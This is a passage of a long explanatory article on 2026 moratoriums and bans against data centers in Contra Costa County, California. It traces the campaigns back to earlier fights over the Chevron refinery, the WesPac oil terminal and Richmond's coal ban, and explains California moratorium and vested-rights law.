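# Opposition to data centers in Contra Costa County and its roots in the refinery fights

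## Who is opposing data centers in Contra Costa County, and why do they speak of refineries?

In 2026 three cities in Contra Costa County, California, halted new data centers. In KQED's *‘In the Shadow of a Refinery’*, published by the San Francisco public broadcaster on 29 November, activists compared the fight against data centers to the one people there have waged for decades against refineries and other polluters. By then Oakley had passed the Bay Area's first moratorium, a temporary halt on new applications, and had voted for the region's first permanent ban. Richmond also had a moratorium, although nobody had proposed a data center there, and so did Pittsburg, where a developer already has approval for one.

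### The county

Contra Costa County lies across the bay from San Francisco. Its heavy industry lines the shore from Richmond in the west, past the refinery towns of Rodeo and Martinez, to Pittsburg and Antioch on the edge of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. KQED named the Chevron refinery in Richmond and a steel mill and power plant in Pittsburg among the county's past and present polluters. The newer suburbs of Oakley and Brentwood, east of Antioch, were built on what was mostly farmland. Brentwood officials have also shown interest in regulating data centers.

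The 2020 census counted about 116,000 people in Richmond, 76,000 in Pittsburg and 43,000 in Oakley. Oakley clearly has the highest median household income of the three. In Richmond, 45.5% of residents are Latino and 16.4% are Black, according to Census Bureau figures in Focal News' *Contra Costa Cities Race to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

Richmond has a large refinery within its limits. Pittsburg has none, though its residents have lived with other heavy industry and with refineries a few miles to the west. Oakley, the first of these cities to act, has none either, so the refinery history probably doesn't explain all of the opposition.

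### What a data center needs from a town

A data center houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Online communication, shopping and banking already depend on these buildings (Fortune, 2026), and AI has sharply increased demand for them. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives requires more computation. Fortune reported more than 1,000 pending data center proposals in the United States in June 2026. California ranks third among the states in data center density, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). Its legislature recently passed laws to make new projects more transparent, but local governments across the state have signaled that they want more than disclosure.

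Pittsburg offers a concrete case of what one building requires. AVAIO Digital, a Connecticut developer, plans a data center named Perseus on a golf course that the city closed in 2018. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, gives it three stories, 347,740 square feet and 96 megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of electric power, and here it measures the most that the building can draw at once. (The article has Perseus "generating" the 96 MW. Data centers consume power, so the figure makes more sense as demand.)

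Perseus's 96 MW is a lot of power for a town the size of Pittsburg. In Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, officials equated 369 MW of proposed data centers with the electricity use of about 300,000 homes. At that ratio, Perseus at full power would use as much electricity as 78,000 homes, or roughly one home for every person in Pittsburg. The conversion is crude, since household use differs between Seattle and California and data centers seldom run at their maximum, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

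Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which many data centers use water to remove. Fortune lists heavy water use, noise and air pollution among the harms that neighbors notice. AVAIO plans to cool Perseus with recycled water, which should ease concerns about drinking water, though not about noise or air pollution.

Data centers also need land, preferably close to a strong electricity supply. Silicon Valley is running short of both, as the property news service CoStar explained in *Developers look to new frontiers for data centers*, and investors have started to look elsewhere around the bay. CoStar described Pittsburg as having industrial roots and relatively cheap land and power.

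Data centers also need backup generators to keep servers running when the grid fails. These are usually diesel engines, which operators also run in regular tests. Perseus would have 37 of them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability* that companies increasingly run such engines outside emergencies as well. That is a national claim from a page campaigning against a federal rule change, and it doesn't show how AVAIO would run the generators at Perseus. The generators matter a good deal to the comparison with refineries because they burn fuel on site, near residents.

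### Environmental justice

The activists' vocabulary comes from the environmental justice movement. Environmental justice is the principle that poor and minority communities should not bear more pollution than others and should have a say in what developers build near them. California's government code similarly defines it as the "fair treatment and meaningful involvement" of people of all races, cultures, incomes and national origins in environmental law and policy.

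Both versions include a demand about outcomes and a demand about procedure, and a city can meet one but not the other. A council might hold exemplary hearings and still put every smokestack in the same neighborhood, or it might spread industry evenly across town without consulting residents.

Advocates had applied the idea to data centers before most of the Contra Costa votes. In National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* (2026), the conservation group described a familiar fight over land, water, energy, pollution and public money, and over "who gets a meaningful say before decisions are made." Kneese and Marrinan (2025), in *Beyond Silicon Valley*, traced a longer Californian history. They start from a leaking solvent tank at Fairchild Semiconductor that contaminated drinking-water wells in San Jose. Its discovery in the early 1980s led residents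 to found the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, which tied chemical exposure in the electronics industry to miscarriages, birth defects and cancer among workers. Later came campaigns against warehouses in working-class communities of color, some of which won. Kneese and Marrinan see data centers as the next wave in that series. (They also wrote that a lawsuit had helped stop the Pittsburg project. Reporting from 2026 shows that the project is very much alive.)

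In Richmond the movement has long addressed more than pollution. Saeteurn, a local organizer who spoke to Grist about campaigns for rent control and tenants' rights, linked those campaigns to the refinery: "We're here next to a refinery because of racism." Someone who holds that view would first ask why anyone would propose a data center there, and then what it would emit.

### The opponents

Communities for a Better Environment (CBE), a California environmental justice group active in Richmond, is the clearest link between the old campaigns and the new one. CBE's *No Data Centers in Richmond*, a call to a rally on 15 September, shows that the organizers know how to fill a council chamber. They scheduled a community dinner at 5:00, a rally at 5:30 and the council meeting at 6:00, handed out signs and patches, and asked people who did not want to speak to take a seat and stay through the vote.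 They called a moratorium "the first step towards a ban." *Richmond approves pause on developing new data centers* (Khalid, 2026) reports that the council voted for a 45-day halt that night.

Pittsburg has a coalition called Stop Pittsburg Data Center. One member, Marifer Miranda, wants the group to look beyond Perseus to any other data center in the city, because residents have already breathed pollution from nearby industry. This account comes secondhand from Focal News, which retold KQED's story a day later.

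Many of the people who turned up in Pittsburg, though, appear not to have campaigned before. They organized through social media, and *Hundreds flood Pittsburg council meeting to oppose data center* (Tenorio Molina, 2026) describes hundreds of them attending the council meeting on 15 June. Mark Linde, a 68-year-old lifelong resident, had spent the preceding weeks rallying neighbors on Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network. KTVU's *Pittsburg controversy over data center on old Delta View Golf Course* reported more than 13,000 signatures on an online petition against the project. That would be about one for every six residents if all the signers lived in Pittsburg, but some may live elsewhere.

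These residents' objections overlap only partly with the refinery story. The organizers of one petition, *Stop the data center from coming to Pittsburg CA*, wrote that the city had made progress with housing, parks and local businesses, and that a data center didn't fit the future that residents had in mind. *Residents Blast Pittsburg City Council Over Data Center Approval* (ContraCosta.news, 2026) reports that speakers at the June meeting also worried about a connection between data centers and Flock cameras, which read license plates for the police. Some promised to return to every meeting and to change the council in the November election. Tempers rose over the summer, and by September a councilmember was reporting death threats (Maxwell, 2026, *East Bay Official Says She's Gotten Death Threats*).

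In late October the council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium on future construction phases. Quintana (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium amidst heated pushback*, described it as the latest such pause by a Bay Area city. Residents had asked for a halt to Perseus itself, according to Hughes (2026) in *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium on data centers amid public backlash*.

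A refinery campaign has also turned into a data center campaign in Philadelphia. Philly Thrive, which grew out of the effort to shut down the city's oil refinery, now works to keep data centers out of its neighborhood, according to PhillyCAM's *Resistance to AI Data Centers in Southwest Philly*. The two campaigns share people and methods, which an experienced group can carry from a refinery to a data center whether or not the two do similar harm.

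### Four claims inside the comparison

Activists who compare data centers to refineries are making several claims, four of which can be checked against evidence. Each of the four could be true even if the others are false.

One argument is that industry picks towns it expects not to refuse. Miguel Alvarado, a Pittsburg resident who spoke through a translator, suggested to KTVU that developers take data centers to Lafayette or Walnut Creek, two wealthier cities in the middle of the county. According to Focal News, Richmond council member Sue Wilson made the point more explicitly, saying people assume that rich cities can afford to say no, while cities like Richmond will take whatever comes. The obvious alternative, given in CoStar, is that developers come for cheap land and power. The two explanations are hard to separate, since land near heavy industry may be cheap because of the industry.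 The best evidence would be a record of which other sites a developer considered and why it dropped them. Richmond can't provide one because it hasn't had a data center proposal.

Activists also argue that a new source of pollution would add to an already heavy cumulative burden, the combined effect of all pollution sources on one community. KQED reported that cities in the county were questioning the effects of data centers on top of those from existing plants. Focal News reports that Shiva Mishek of CBE makes the health case by pointing to asthma, heart disease and low birth weights along the industrial corridor. A source far smaller than a refinery could still harm people who already have heart or lung disease, so the argument doesn't require a data center to pollute as much as a refinery, though people often misread it that way. It does require the added pollution to be large enough to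 affect health, which evidence of existing illness can't show by itself.

The project's economic benefits are also in dispute. Alvarado told KTVU that it "will not generate real local jobs" and that the company would probably bring in staff from outside, leaving Pittsburg with the traffic. On this view, the town would host the machinery while technology companies across the bay got the profits and most of the good jobs. The City of Pittsburg, however, presents Perseus on its project website as a source of long-term economic development on "employment-generating land." The two sides disagree about permanent jobs and tax receipts, and about what would be a fair return for living next door to the project.

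The last complaint is that officials consult residents too late. Mike Burkholder, the publisher of a local news site, raised it the day before the June meeting in an editorial titled *Pittsburg's Tone-Deaf Response to Data Center Concerns* (Burkholder, 2026). He warned that the November election could become a referendum on the city's openness as much as on a data center. Speakers at the meeting asked that decisions go through the planning commission and the council in public, instead of through an administrator.

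"Too late" can describe two different complaints, since the plan was no secret. The council voted to close the golf course in May 2018 and agreed a month later to begin the process for a technology park on about 100 acres, according to ContraCosta.news headlines from that year. Linde has known about the data center since 2018 and raised his concerns at countless meetings, DanvilleSanRamon reported. His complaint is that residents had too little part in the decision, and he asked the council for a two-year moratorium and a citizens' oversight committee. Someone who first heard of Perseus in 2026, two years after the city approved it, has a complaint about notice. Mailing lists and hearing records could settle that complaint, but settling Linde's is harder and would take evidence that officials changed something, or declined to, because of what residents said.

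## What did the county's refinery fights win and lose?

Residents of Contra Costa County who fought refineries, an oil terminal and a coal port sometimes changed what officials and companies did, but speaking at hearings was rarely enough. Most of their wins also took a lawsuit, an ally in state government or a measure headed for the ballot. In one case, a fall in oil prices may have mattered as much as the protests.

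The main opponent in the county's refinery fights was Chevron, whose Richmond refinery covers about 2,900 acres. Parts of five residential neighborhoods are within a mile of the refinery. Richmond residents keep fighting Chevron even though the city depends on the company, its largest employer and taxpayer.

CBE had already beaten Chevron in court in 2004. That October, the state Court of Appeal held that Richmond should have prepared an environmental impact report (EIR) for a gasoline project that included tanks for liquid propane gas, according to *Richmond Loses EIR Suit on Chevron's LPG Project* (Butt, 2004). The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires an EIR, a full study, when a project may do significant harm. Tom Butt, who later became Richmond's mayor, complained that the city's planners habitually went easy on Chevron.

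### The refinery expansion

In April 2005 Chevron applied to replace and upgrade parts of the refinery, including its hydrogen plant and power plant. The company wanted to process crude oil with up to 3% sulfur, while the existing equipment could handle about 2%. CBE, the West County Toxics Coalition and the Asian Pacific Environmental Network (APEN) suspected that Chevron also wanted to process heavier crude. Heavier crude needs more intensive processing, and the groups expected it to bring more pollution, accidents and flaring (burning off excess gas). In its EIR, the city denied that the project would make heavier crude possible, so it never studied how heavier crude would affect nearby residents.

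The California Court of Appeal later reviewed the evidence in detail in *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010). Greg Karras, CBE's senior scientist, examined how the refinery's units feed one another. Chevron planned to raise the flow through one of them, a cracker, from about 42,700 barrels a day to about 80,000. The cracker takes material from a solvent deasphalter, which handles the heavy residue in crude oil. Karras argued that with a bigger cracker, more residue could pass through the deasphalter, and the refinery could take in heavier oil. The city had not listed the deasphalter as part of the project.

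An expert working for the state attorney general agreed with Karras. Chevron had in effect told investors the same thing, stating in its annual federal securities filing that the project would increase its flexibility to process heavier crude.

The city hired its own expert, who sided with the EIR but relied partly on Chevron data that nobody else could see. He recommended limiting the flow through the deasphalter to about 48,700 barrels a day. At Chevron's insistence, the council raised the limit to 56,000, the most the unit could handle.

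The council's hearing began on 15 July 2008 and ran into the early hours of 17 July. On the first night, Chevron offered a $61 million package of civic improvements. In return, the city would, among other things, fast-track later permits for the project. The council approved the expansion 5 to 4.

The three groups sued that September. In July 2009 a trial judge threw out the EIR, canceled the permits and stopped construction. The Court of Appeal agreed in April 2010 that the EIR was inadequate, mainly because it didn't make clear whether the refinery would be able to process heavier crude. The judges also objected that the city had given Chevron up to a year after approval to write a plan for offsetting the project's added greenhouse gas emissions, which the city estimated could reach 898,000 metric tons a year. The EIR listed some measures Chevron might consider, without estimating what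 any would achieve. The judges wrote that the city should have held off approving the project until it had a real plan.

Chevron won one point, over a planned 21.5-mile hydrogen pipeline. The groups had argued that the city should have studied the pipeline as part of the expansion, but the judges accepted that it was a separate project, which another company wanted to build.

The judges held that an approval is void, right or wrong, if the council and the public lacked the information that CEQA requires. They didn't forbid the expansion or find that it would hurt anyone, and Chevron was free to come back with a better study. By 2014 the city had drafted an EIR for another Chevron expansion plan, and the state attorney general, Kamala Harris, sent the city ten pages of criticism, according to East Bay Express' *AG Kamala Harris Criticizes Chevron's Richmond Refinery Expansion Plan*. The lawsuit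 had won the groups several years of delay and a good deal of disclosure, but no lasting limit on the refinery.

### The 2012 fire

Richmond's mayor, Gayle McLaughlin, had warned during the city's review of the first expansion plan of accidents in neighborhoods that already had too much pollution and risk. On 6 August 2012, a badly corroded pipe ruptured in the refinery's crude unit. Flammable vapor surrounded 19 workers. Eighteen escaped before it ignited and one escaped afterwards. The incident caused six minor injuries, but the smoke drifted over the surrounding towns.

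The usual figure for the public harm from the Chevron refinery fire is 15,000 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, wrote in *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) that the fire sent more than 15,000 residents to the hospital. In an earlier announcement, the agency wrote that 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the weeks after the fire, which is the more careful wording and the better one to use. Ostrander (2023) reported in *After Oil* that most of them had respiratory complaints, but the number who sought treatment doesn't show how many were seriously ill.

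Investigators found that Chevron had repeatedly failed over ten years to upgrade the corroded piping. Rafael Moure-Eraso, the chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that on the day of the leak, managers should have shut the unit down as soon as anyone saw it. Instead, firefighters stripped insulation off the pipe to look for the leak while flammable liquid was still running through it.

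The direct penalties were modest. California's workplace safety agency issued 25 citations and proposed fines totaling nearly $1 million, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Richmond also sued Chevron.

The fire had a larger effect on state regulation. Union leaders and APEN campaigned together for stronger refinery safety rules, Richmondside reported, and California tightened them. Both had an obvious reason to join, since a failed pipe can kill workers nearby and send smoke to people farther away. The gain may not be permanent, as KQED noted that by 2025 state officials were considering rolling back some of the rules.

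### The oil terminal in Pittsburg

Pittsburg's fight is the nearest local precedent for the one over Perseus because it was also about a facility that didn't exist yet. WesPac wanted to turn an idle tank farm that had belonged to the utility PG&E into a terminal that would receive crude oil by ship, pipeline and rail and send it to Bay Area refineries. It planned to handle 242,000 barrels a day, about as much as the Chevron refinery processes. The old tanks were less than half a mile from hundreds of houses and apartments, according to *Pittsburg*, a report for the Contra Costa Times (Richards, 2015). The plan included up to five 104-car oil trains a week, at a time when such trains had been derailing and exploding elsewhere in North America.

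Residents formed the Pittsburg Ethics Council to stop WesPac's proposed oil terminal. Another local group, the Pittsburg Defense Council, collected more than 5,000 signatures. In January 2014, opponents marched on city hall. KQED's *Proposed Pittsburg Oil Project Draws Protest* put the crowd at about 150. Bailey (2014), in *California Attorney General Tells Major Oil Terminal Developer, WesPac, to Hold Up*, wrote of hundreds at what seems to have been the same march, but she worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the terminal.

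Either way, it was a smaller crowd than the one that protested against Perseus in June 2026. But the WesPac opponents also had an unfinished city review in their favor. That same week, Harris, the attorney general, sent Pittsburg an eleven-page letter about "fundamental defects" in the draft EIR. In Bailey's summary, Harris wrote that the city had failed to properly analyze local air pollution, accident risks, and the effects on other towns where refineries would process the oil. The city concluded that it needed to add information and put the study out for comment again, according to the City of Pittsburg's *WesPac Pittsburg Energy Infrastructure Project*.

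In early 2015 WesPac dropped oil trains from its proposal. Its project manager, Art Diefenbach, blamed the regulatory environment surrounding oil by rail and acknowledged that local and national protests had played a part. On 16 November the company withdrew the whole application. The city manager said WesPac gave no reason.

Opponents counted this as their victory. Splash247, a shipping news site, attributed it instead to low oil prices and plentiful supplies, which left WesPac unable to interest enough customers. The price had fallen from almost $108 a barrel in June 2014 to under $38 by December 2015. I doubt anyone can separate the two causes completely, but they are compatible. The opponents and the attorney general delayed the project until the market no longer favored it. If Pittsburg had accepted its draft EIR in 2013, WesPac might have begun building while oil still sold for around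 $100 a barrel.

Pete Longmire, a Pittsburg council member who had stayed neutral, said some residents had wanted the terminal for its jobs. He and a colleague said the council had never received enough detail to judge the project. By contrast, the city approved the Perseus data center two years before the large protests began.

### Coal in Richmond

Richmond's campaign against coal had the harder aim of stopping an existing business from handling it. The privately owned Levin-Richmond Terminal shipped almost 1 million metric tons of coal to Japan and South Korea in 2018, and residents worried about breathing the dust. According to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, an ordinance against storing and handling coal first came up that year, after the terminal had begun storing more of it to meet demand in Asia.

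The council passed the ordinance on 14 January 2020. It covered both coal and petroleum coke, a refinery byproduct that also passes through the terminal, and gave the owner three years to stop handling them. At the time, the terminal handled about a quarter of the coal leaving the West Coast, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Richmond bans coal, joining West Coast cities blocking export route to Asia* (2020), although American coal made up only about 3% of the coal that Asia-Pacific countries imported. The ban could therefore protect the neighbors from dust without making much difference to the climate.

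Gary Levin, the terminal's chief executive, said the ordinance would put him out of business. His fear was reasonable, because coal made up about 65% of the terminal's business and petroleum coke another 15%. The company, which had about 60 employees, sued, and so did the oil company Phillips 66, the state of Utah and the coal's Utah supplier. All argued that the ordinance was unconstitutional. Richmond had reason to worry, because a federal judge had struck down a similar ban in Oakland.

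The parties settled in November 2021. The companies got until 31 December 2026 to stop handling coal, nearly four years longer than the ordinance had allowed, and agreed to stricter dust control in the meantime. The settlement still allowed coal handling when KQED ran its story on the data center protests, about a month before the deadline. In KQED's *'A Blueprint for Other Cities'*, a Sierra Club attorney recommended the deal to other places with the same problem.

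Butt was less impressed with the settlement. As mayor, he had put off the council's vote in December 2019 to seek an agreement with Levin. In *Coal Settlement Not What It Seems* (Butt, 2021), he argued that Richmond had spent a great deal of time and money on a result it could have had three years earlier. He had a political quarrel with the council members who were celebrating, and we can't know what Levin would have accepted if he hadn't faced a ban.

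Earthjustice, which had represented environmental organizations in the case, called the outcome a legal victory in *This Community Fought To Take Their City Back from Big Coal*. But a court dismissed the terminal's lawsuit in May 2022 because the two sides had settled, without a final ruling on whether a city may ban coal in this way. Another city that copies Richmond's ordinance therefore risks being sued too.

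### The refinery tax

The refinery fights won their largest sum of money through a proposed tax that never reached voters. In 2024 Richmond's environmental justice groups sought a tax on oil refining, and the city council voted unanimously to have the city attorney prepare it for the November ballot. The mayor and vice mayor hoped the tax would help with an expected $34 million budget shortfall, according to KQED's *Richmond Oil Refining Tax on Chevron, a Major Polluter, Moves Closer*.

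Chevron would have paid $1 for every barrel it refined in the city, for 50 years. The Richmond Progressive Alliance (2024), a local political group that backed the measure, estimated it would raise $60–90 million a year. That looks about right, since the refinery processes about 250,000 barrels a day (Insurance Journal, 2024), which would come to $91 million in a year without interruptions.

Chevron began campaigning against the tax in late July (McCarthy, 2024, *California city pulls Chevron tax measure from the ballot*) and asked to negotiate in August. According to the Progressive Alliance, the company first offered $300 million and the city's negotiators raised that to $550 million. On 14 August the council unanimously accepted the $550 million offer and took the measure off the ballot. Chevron would pay $50 million a year for five years, then $60 million a year for another five (Kennedy,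 2024, *Richmond Will Get $550 Million, Remove Refinery Tax From Ballot*).

Whether this was a good deal depends mostly on how long the refinery lasts. Ten years of the tax would have raised $600–900 million. The settlement gave up between a twelfth and two-fifths of that in exchange for certainty, since the city no longer had to win an election against Chevron's money or the lawsuits that were likely to follow. Over the full 50 years the tax could have brought in $3–4.5 billion, but only if Chevron kept refining at the same rate until the 2070s, which few people expect and many of the tax's supporters were working to prevent.

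Kerry Guerin of CBE, the attorney who wrote the measure, wanted the council to refuse the settlement. Richmondside reported that she told the council the sum was "pennies" to Chevron and that she had not drafted a tax so that the city could settle. Megan Zapanta of APEN Action, a related group, asked the council to reserve some of the money for life after the refinery, including cleaning up the land.

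Two years later, in September 2026, finance staff warned that Richmond's Chevron settlement money could dwindle if the city kept overspending, and they clashed with council members over how to consult residents about its use (Umanzor, 2026, *Richmond's Chevron settlement money could dwindle if city keeps overspending*). Shortly before the November election, a memo about how the city had won the deal set off another dispute (Umanzor, 2026, *How did Richmond really win its $550M Chevron settlement?*). The police union called the memo a political play in the mayor's race, and council member Cesar Zepeda said the negotiators had skirted proper public process.

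Zepeda's complaint deserves some weight. The outcome was good for Richmond's residents, but a company and a few negotiators settled the matter over a few weeks in August, and the voters who had expected to decide it did not get to vote on it.

### Neighbors and refinery workers

Most of the refinery's workers don't live near its pollution. Ostrander cites a University of California, Berkeley, analysis that found only around 150 of the roughly 3,000 workers lived in the Richmond area. In 2021 the Progressive Alliance surveyed more than 400 residents, and 32% thought the refinery benefited the community. Two-thirds said it would be good if Chevron left. The Alliance opposed the oil industry and found respondents at churches and farmers markets and by knocking on doors, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole city. But they suggest that wanting the refinery gone is more than a fringe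 position in Richmond.

Several hundred of the workers went on strike in March 2022, for the first time in more than 40 years. Marisol Cantú, a teacher and activist who had called for Richmond to give up fossil fuels, went to the picket line to support them. When some of her friends introduced themselves as environmentalists, one worker walked away and another swore at them. A union leader took her aside and told her, "If you try to say 'Shut down this refinery,' you will start a war."

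So she and other activists brought sandwiches and fruit. They also worked with the strikers on plant safety. Chevron was running the plant with managers and replacement staff, and the strikers thought the black smoke from its flares pointed to mechanical trouble. Cantú got residents to send photographs and drone images to regulators and set up a meeting between the union and six officials from the regional air agency. Chevron denied any safety problems. The strike ended after more than two months, with smaller gains on pay and healthcare than the union had wanted.

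Workers had by then seen a refinery close. In August 2020 Marathon announced that it would idle its Martinez refinery, and about 700 people got 60 days' notice. Their jobs paid around $50 an hour, among the best wages in the county for people without a four-year degree. A year later more than a quarter of the former employees were still out of work, and those who had found jobs earned about 25% less. APEN welcomed the closure because it would cut pollution. APEN's Christine Cordero told Richmondside that the steelworkers wanted to keep their jobs as long as possible, while residents who had lived with the pollution for decades "wish it were already closed."

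This led to the Contra Costa Refinery Transition Partnership, whose core members are APEN, the United Steelworkers, Steamfitters Local 342 and the Contra Costa Labor Council. They agree that closures are coming and that nobody is ready, but they disagree about when refineries should close, which Cordero says they discuss frankly. In January 2025 the partnership published a 120-page study by the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which estimated that the county had roughly 3,000 direct jobs in oil refining and another 15,000 connected to the industry. The researchers expected closures to reduce the tax revenue that funds essential local services and to leave contaminated land that would keep threatening people's health unless someone paid to clean it up.

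The study soon looked timely. On 1 February 2025 a fire broke out at the other Martinez refinery, which PBF owns. In April Valero announced that it would close or cut back its Benicia refinery, which then had a fire in May. Benicia is across the water in Solano County, although Richmondside counts it as part of Contra Costa, but workers and smoke cross the county line. Marathon's plant has since reopened to make biofuels, with fewer workers. The state funded a pilot program to help displaced oil workers, but Jessie Hammerling, who co-wrote the study, thinks it falls far short of the planning the county needs.

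The partnership is a limited achievement. It has brought unions and environmental groups together but has given neither power over when a refinery closes. CBE, which leads the data center fight in Richmond, is not a core member.

### What the campaigns left behind

The Chevron refinery is still running, and in September 2026 the regional air agency called the cancer risk from it "significant" in nearby Point Richmond (Krans, 2026, *Cancer risk from Chevron is 'significant' in Point Richmond, air district says*). Activists who want the refinery closed have failed to achieve that after decades of effort, but they are now in a better position to fight the next project.

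The refinery fights left local groups with expertise. A group whose own scientist can examine a refinery's equipment and whose own attorney can draft a tax doesn't have to rely on a developer's summary. Residents have also had practice testifying. In March 2008, Richmond's planning commissioners heard five hours of public testimony on the Chevron expansion and still had to continue the hearing on another day.

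In Richmond, campaigners also went into government. In the November 2022 elections, progressives won five of the seven council seats, and Eduardo Martinez, who had spent years urging Chevron to plan for the end of oil, won the mayor's office. Doria Robinson, whose urban farming group had helped feed the strikers, joined the council and later sat on the committee that negotiated with Chevron. B.K. White, a leader of the refinery workers' union whom Chevron had fired, became the mayor's policy director. Richmond halted data centers before anyone had proposed one, and this history may explain that decision better than anything about data centers themselves. Pittsburg has less to build on, because its Ethics Council formed to fight a single terminal and the coalition against Perseus is new.

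The court rulings are useful beyond Richmond. The 2010 decision on the Chevron expansion is published, so lawyers can cite it against any California city that approves a project first and works out how to limit the damage later. A month earlier, CBE had won another case, over a ConocoPhillips refinery project in the Los Angeles area. The state Supreme Court held unanimously that agencies must compare a project with the pollution that actually occurs, rather than the maximum that existing permits allow. The higher figure favors companies because it makes any increase look smaller.

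Residents have also kept watching the air, and Cantú went on documenting flares with Chevron workers after the strike. In October 2026, Contra Costa County, Richmond and Benicia were due to share $65 million from regulators' penalties on industry, to spend on clean energy, public health and pollution reduction, according to Young (2026) in *$65M in Air District penalties go to Contra Costa County, Richmond, Benicia*.

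People also learned to distrust reassurance, with good reason. The appeal judges wrote that the city's conclusions about Chevron's crude oil called for "blind faith in vague subjective characterizations." In Pittsburg, WesPac's manager promised that a terminal for hundreds of thousands of barrels of oil a day would be "completely silent and odorless." These cases are not evidence that AVAIO is wrong about its generators or its cooling water, but they do mean that county residents have heard developers offer conclusions without supporting figures before.

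## What can a California city lawfully stop?

A California city can keep out data centers it hasn't approved, but it has much less power to stop one after approving it. Councils may change their rules for future projects, but the law protects developers who have already relied on the old rules. Cities also share control with state and regional agencies, and their zoning may not apply on some public land.

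### How an emergency moratorium works

Oakley, Richmond and Pittsburg all acted under section 65858 of California's Government Code. According to FindLaw's copy, current as of January 2026, the section allows a council to halt a land use for up to two years. The use must be one that might conflict with a change to zoning or planning documents that the council is studying or intends to study within a reasonable time.

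A council can adopt the moratorium in one evening, without the hearings that new zoning normally requires, but four-fifths of its members must vote for it. That means four votes on Oakley's five-member council and six on Richmond's seven-member council, where any two members could block it. Approving a large project usually takes only a simple majority.

The members must also find that there is a "current and immediate threat" to residents' health, safety or welfare and that approving more permits would cause it.

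The first ordinance lasts 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the council can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Each extension needs another four-fifths vote. Ten days before each deadline, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. Oakley adopted its moratorium on 14 April 2026, so its latest possible dates are as follows.

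| Stage | Longest duration | Report due | Moratorium ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinance | 45 days | 19 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| First extension | 10 months and 15 days | 3 April 2027 | 13 April 2027 |
| Second extension | 1 year | 3 April 2028 | 13 April 2028 |

One Oakley council member asked whether the city could adopt the full two years at once, and the city attorney, Derek Cole, said no, according to Contra Costa News. But a council that gives notice and holds a hearing before its first vote can follow the initial 45 days with a single extension of 22 months and 15 days, for the same two-year total.

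A moratorium expires if the council doesn't extend it by the deadline. *California Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, lists a 45-day halt on data centers in Montebello, near Los Angeles, that seems to have lapsed in March 2026 without an extension. When two years run out, a council can't adopt the same moratorium again, because a new one has to respond to different circumstances.

### The weak point

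A moratorium is easiest to attack in court on its required finding of a threat. In a letter about housing, the California Attorney General (2023) warned that an emergency ordinance without the required findings is invalid, citing a case from Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles that had stopped processing applications for new charter schools. The city pointed to numerous inquiries and requests from people who wanted to open them. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Court of Appeal struck down the moratorium in 2019 because these did not amount to a current and immediate threat.

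Contra Costa's cities could face the same objection. Oakley's staff report listed demands on energy and water, noise, poorer air quality and falling property values, but it described these as problems that communities had experienced nationwide. By the time of the vote, a developer had dropped data centers from the only Oakley project that had included them. Richmond had no proposal, so its case appears weaker than Huntington Park's.

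Still, a data center can plausibly harm its neighbors' health in ways that a school can't, so a judge might be more receptive to a city's attempt to stop one. And if nobody has applied to build a data center, nobody has an obvious reason to sue the city. But the plaintiff in Huntington Park was an association of charter schools, and a data center trade group could also sue.

### Permanent bans

A council can pass a permanent ban by a simple majority, without an emergency, because the ban is an ordinary change to the zoning code. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then the council holds its own hearing. The council votes once to introduce the ordinance and again, at least five days later, to adopt it. The ban can't take effect for another 30 days under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9235*, which makes an exception for urgent ordinances that pass with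 four-fifths of the vote. During those 30 days, opponents can collect signatures to force a referendum.

The process takes months, and a developer could apply in the meantime, so cities usually adopt a moratorium first. Cole told Oakley's council that the decision would be harder if someone proposed a data center before the city had a moratorium.

The city council of Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, adopted a moratorium in January 2026, extended it in March, and in April unanimously banned data centers citywide and declared them a public nuisance. It also put a companion measure on the June ballot. A ban adopted by voters is harder to undo because a later council can repeal a council ordinance by another vote but generally needs another election to repeal one that voters adopted.

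California gives cities a good deal of freedom to refuse data centers, which lack the legal protections that housing has. The state has repeatedly limited cities' power to refuse housing, and section 65858 requires a council to make extra findings before extending a moratorium that blocks apartment buildings.

### Approved projects

A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish an approved project even if the rules change later. In California, a developer normally gets this right only after obtaining a valid building permit and then doing substantial work or taking on substantial costs in good faith. The leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission*, which the state Supreme Court decided in 1976. Avco had an approved subdivision on the Orange County coast and had spent more than $2 million on it, mostly on grading and utilities, when a new law required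 it to get a coastal permit. The court held that Avco had no right to continue without that permit because it didn't yet have building permits.

Under that rule alone, a moratorium could stop many approved projects. Section 65858 extends to building permits, so a data center that had passed every hearing but had not yet received its building permit could still be stopped.

Developers of large projects therefore rarely rely on the rule alone. In 1979 the legislature allowed cities to sign development agreements, contracts that freeze the local rules for one project, often for a decade or more. A later council that applies a new ban to the site can expect a lawsuit for breach of contract. Some subdivision maps give similar protection for a shorter time.

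A specific plan, which sets detailed rules for one area, gives a developer weaker protection. It may list data centers among the permitted uses, and a developer can use the environmental study the city did for the plan. But the plan is legislation that the council can amend, so it doesn't guarantee that the permitted uses will stay the same.

Whether a moratorium can apply to an approved project thus depends on that project's paperwork. Most councils avoid testing this by writing their moratoriums to cover only new applications or, as in Pittsburg, future phases, because a developer with tens of millions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to sue.

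### The other agencies that decide

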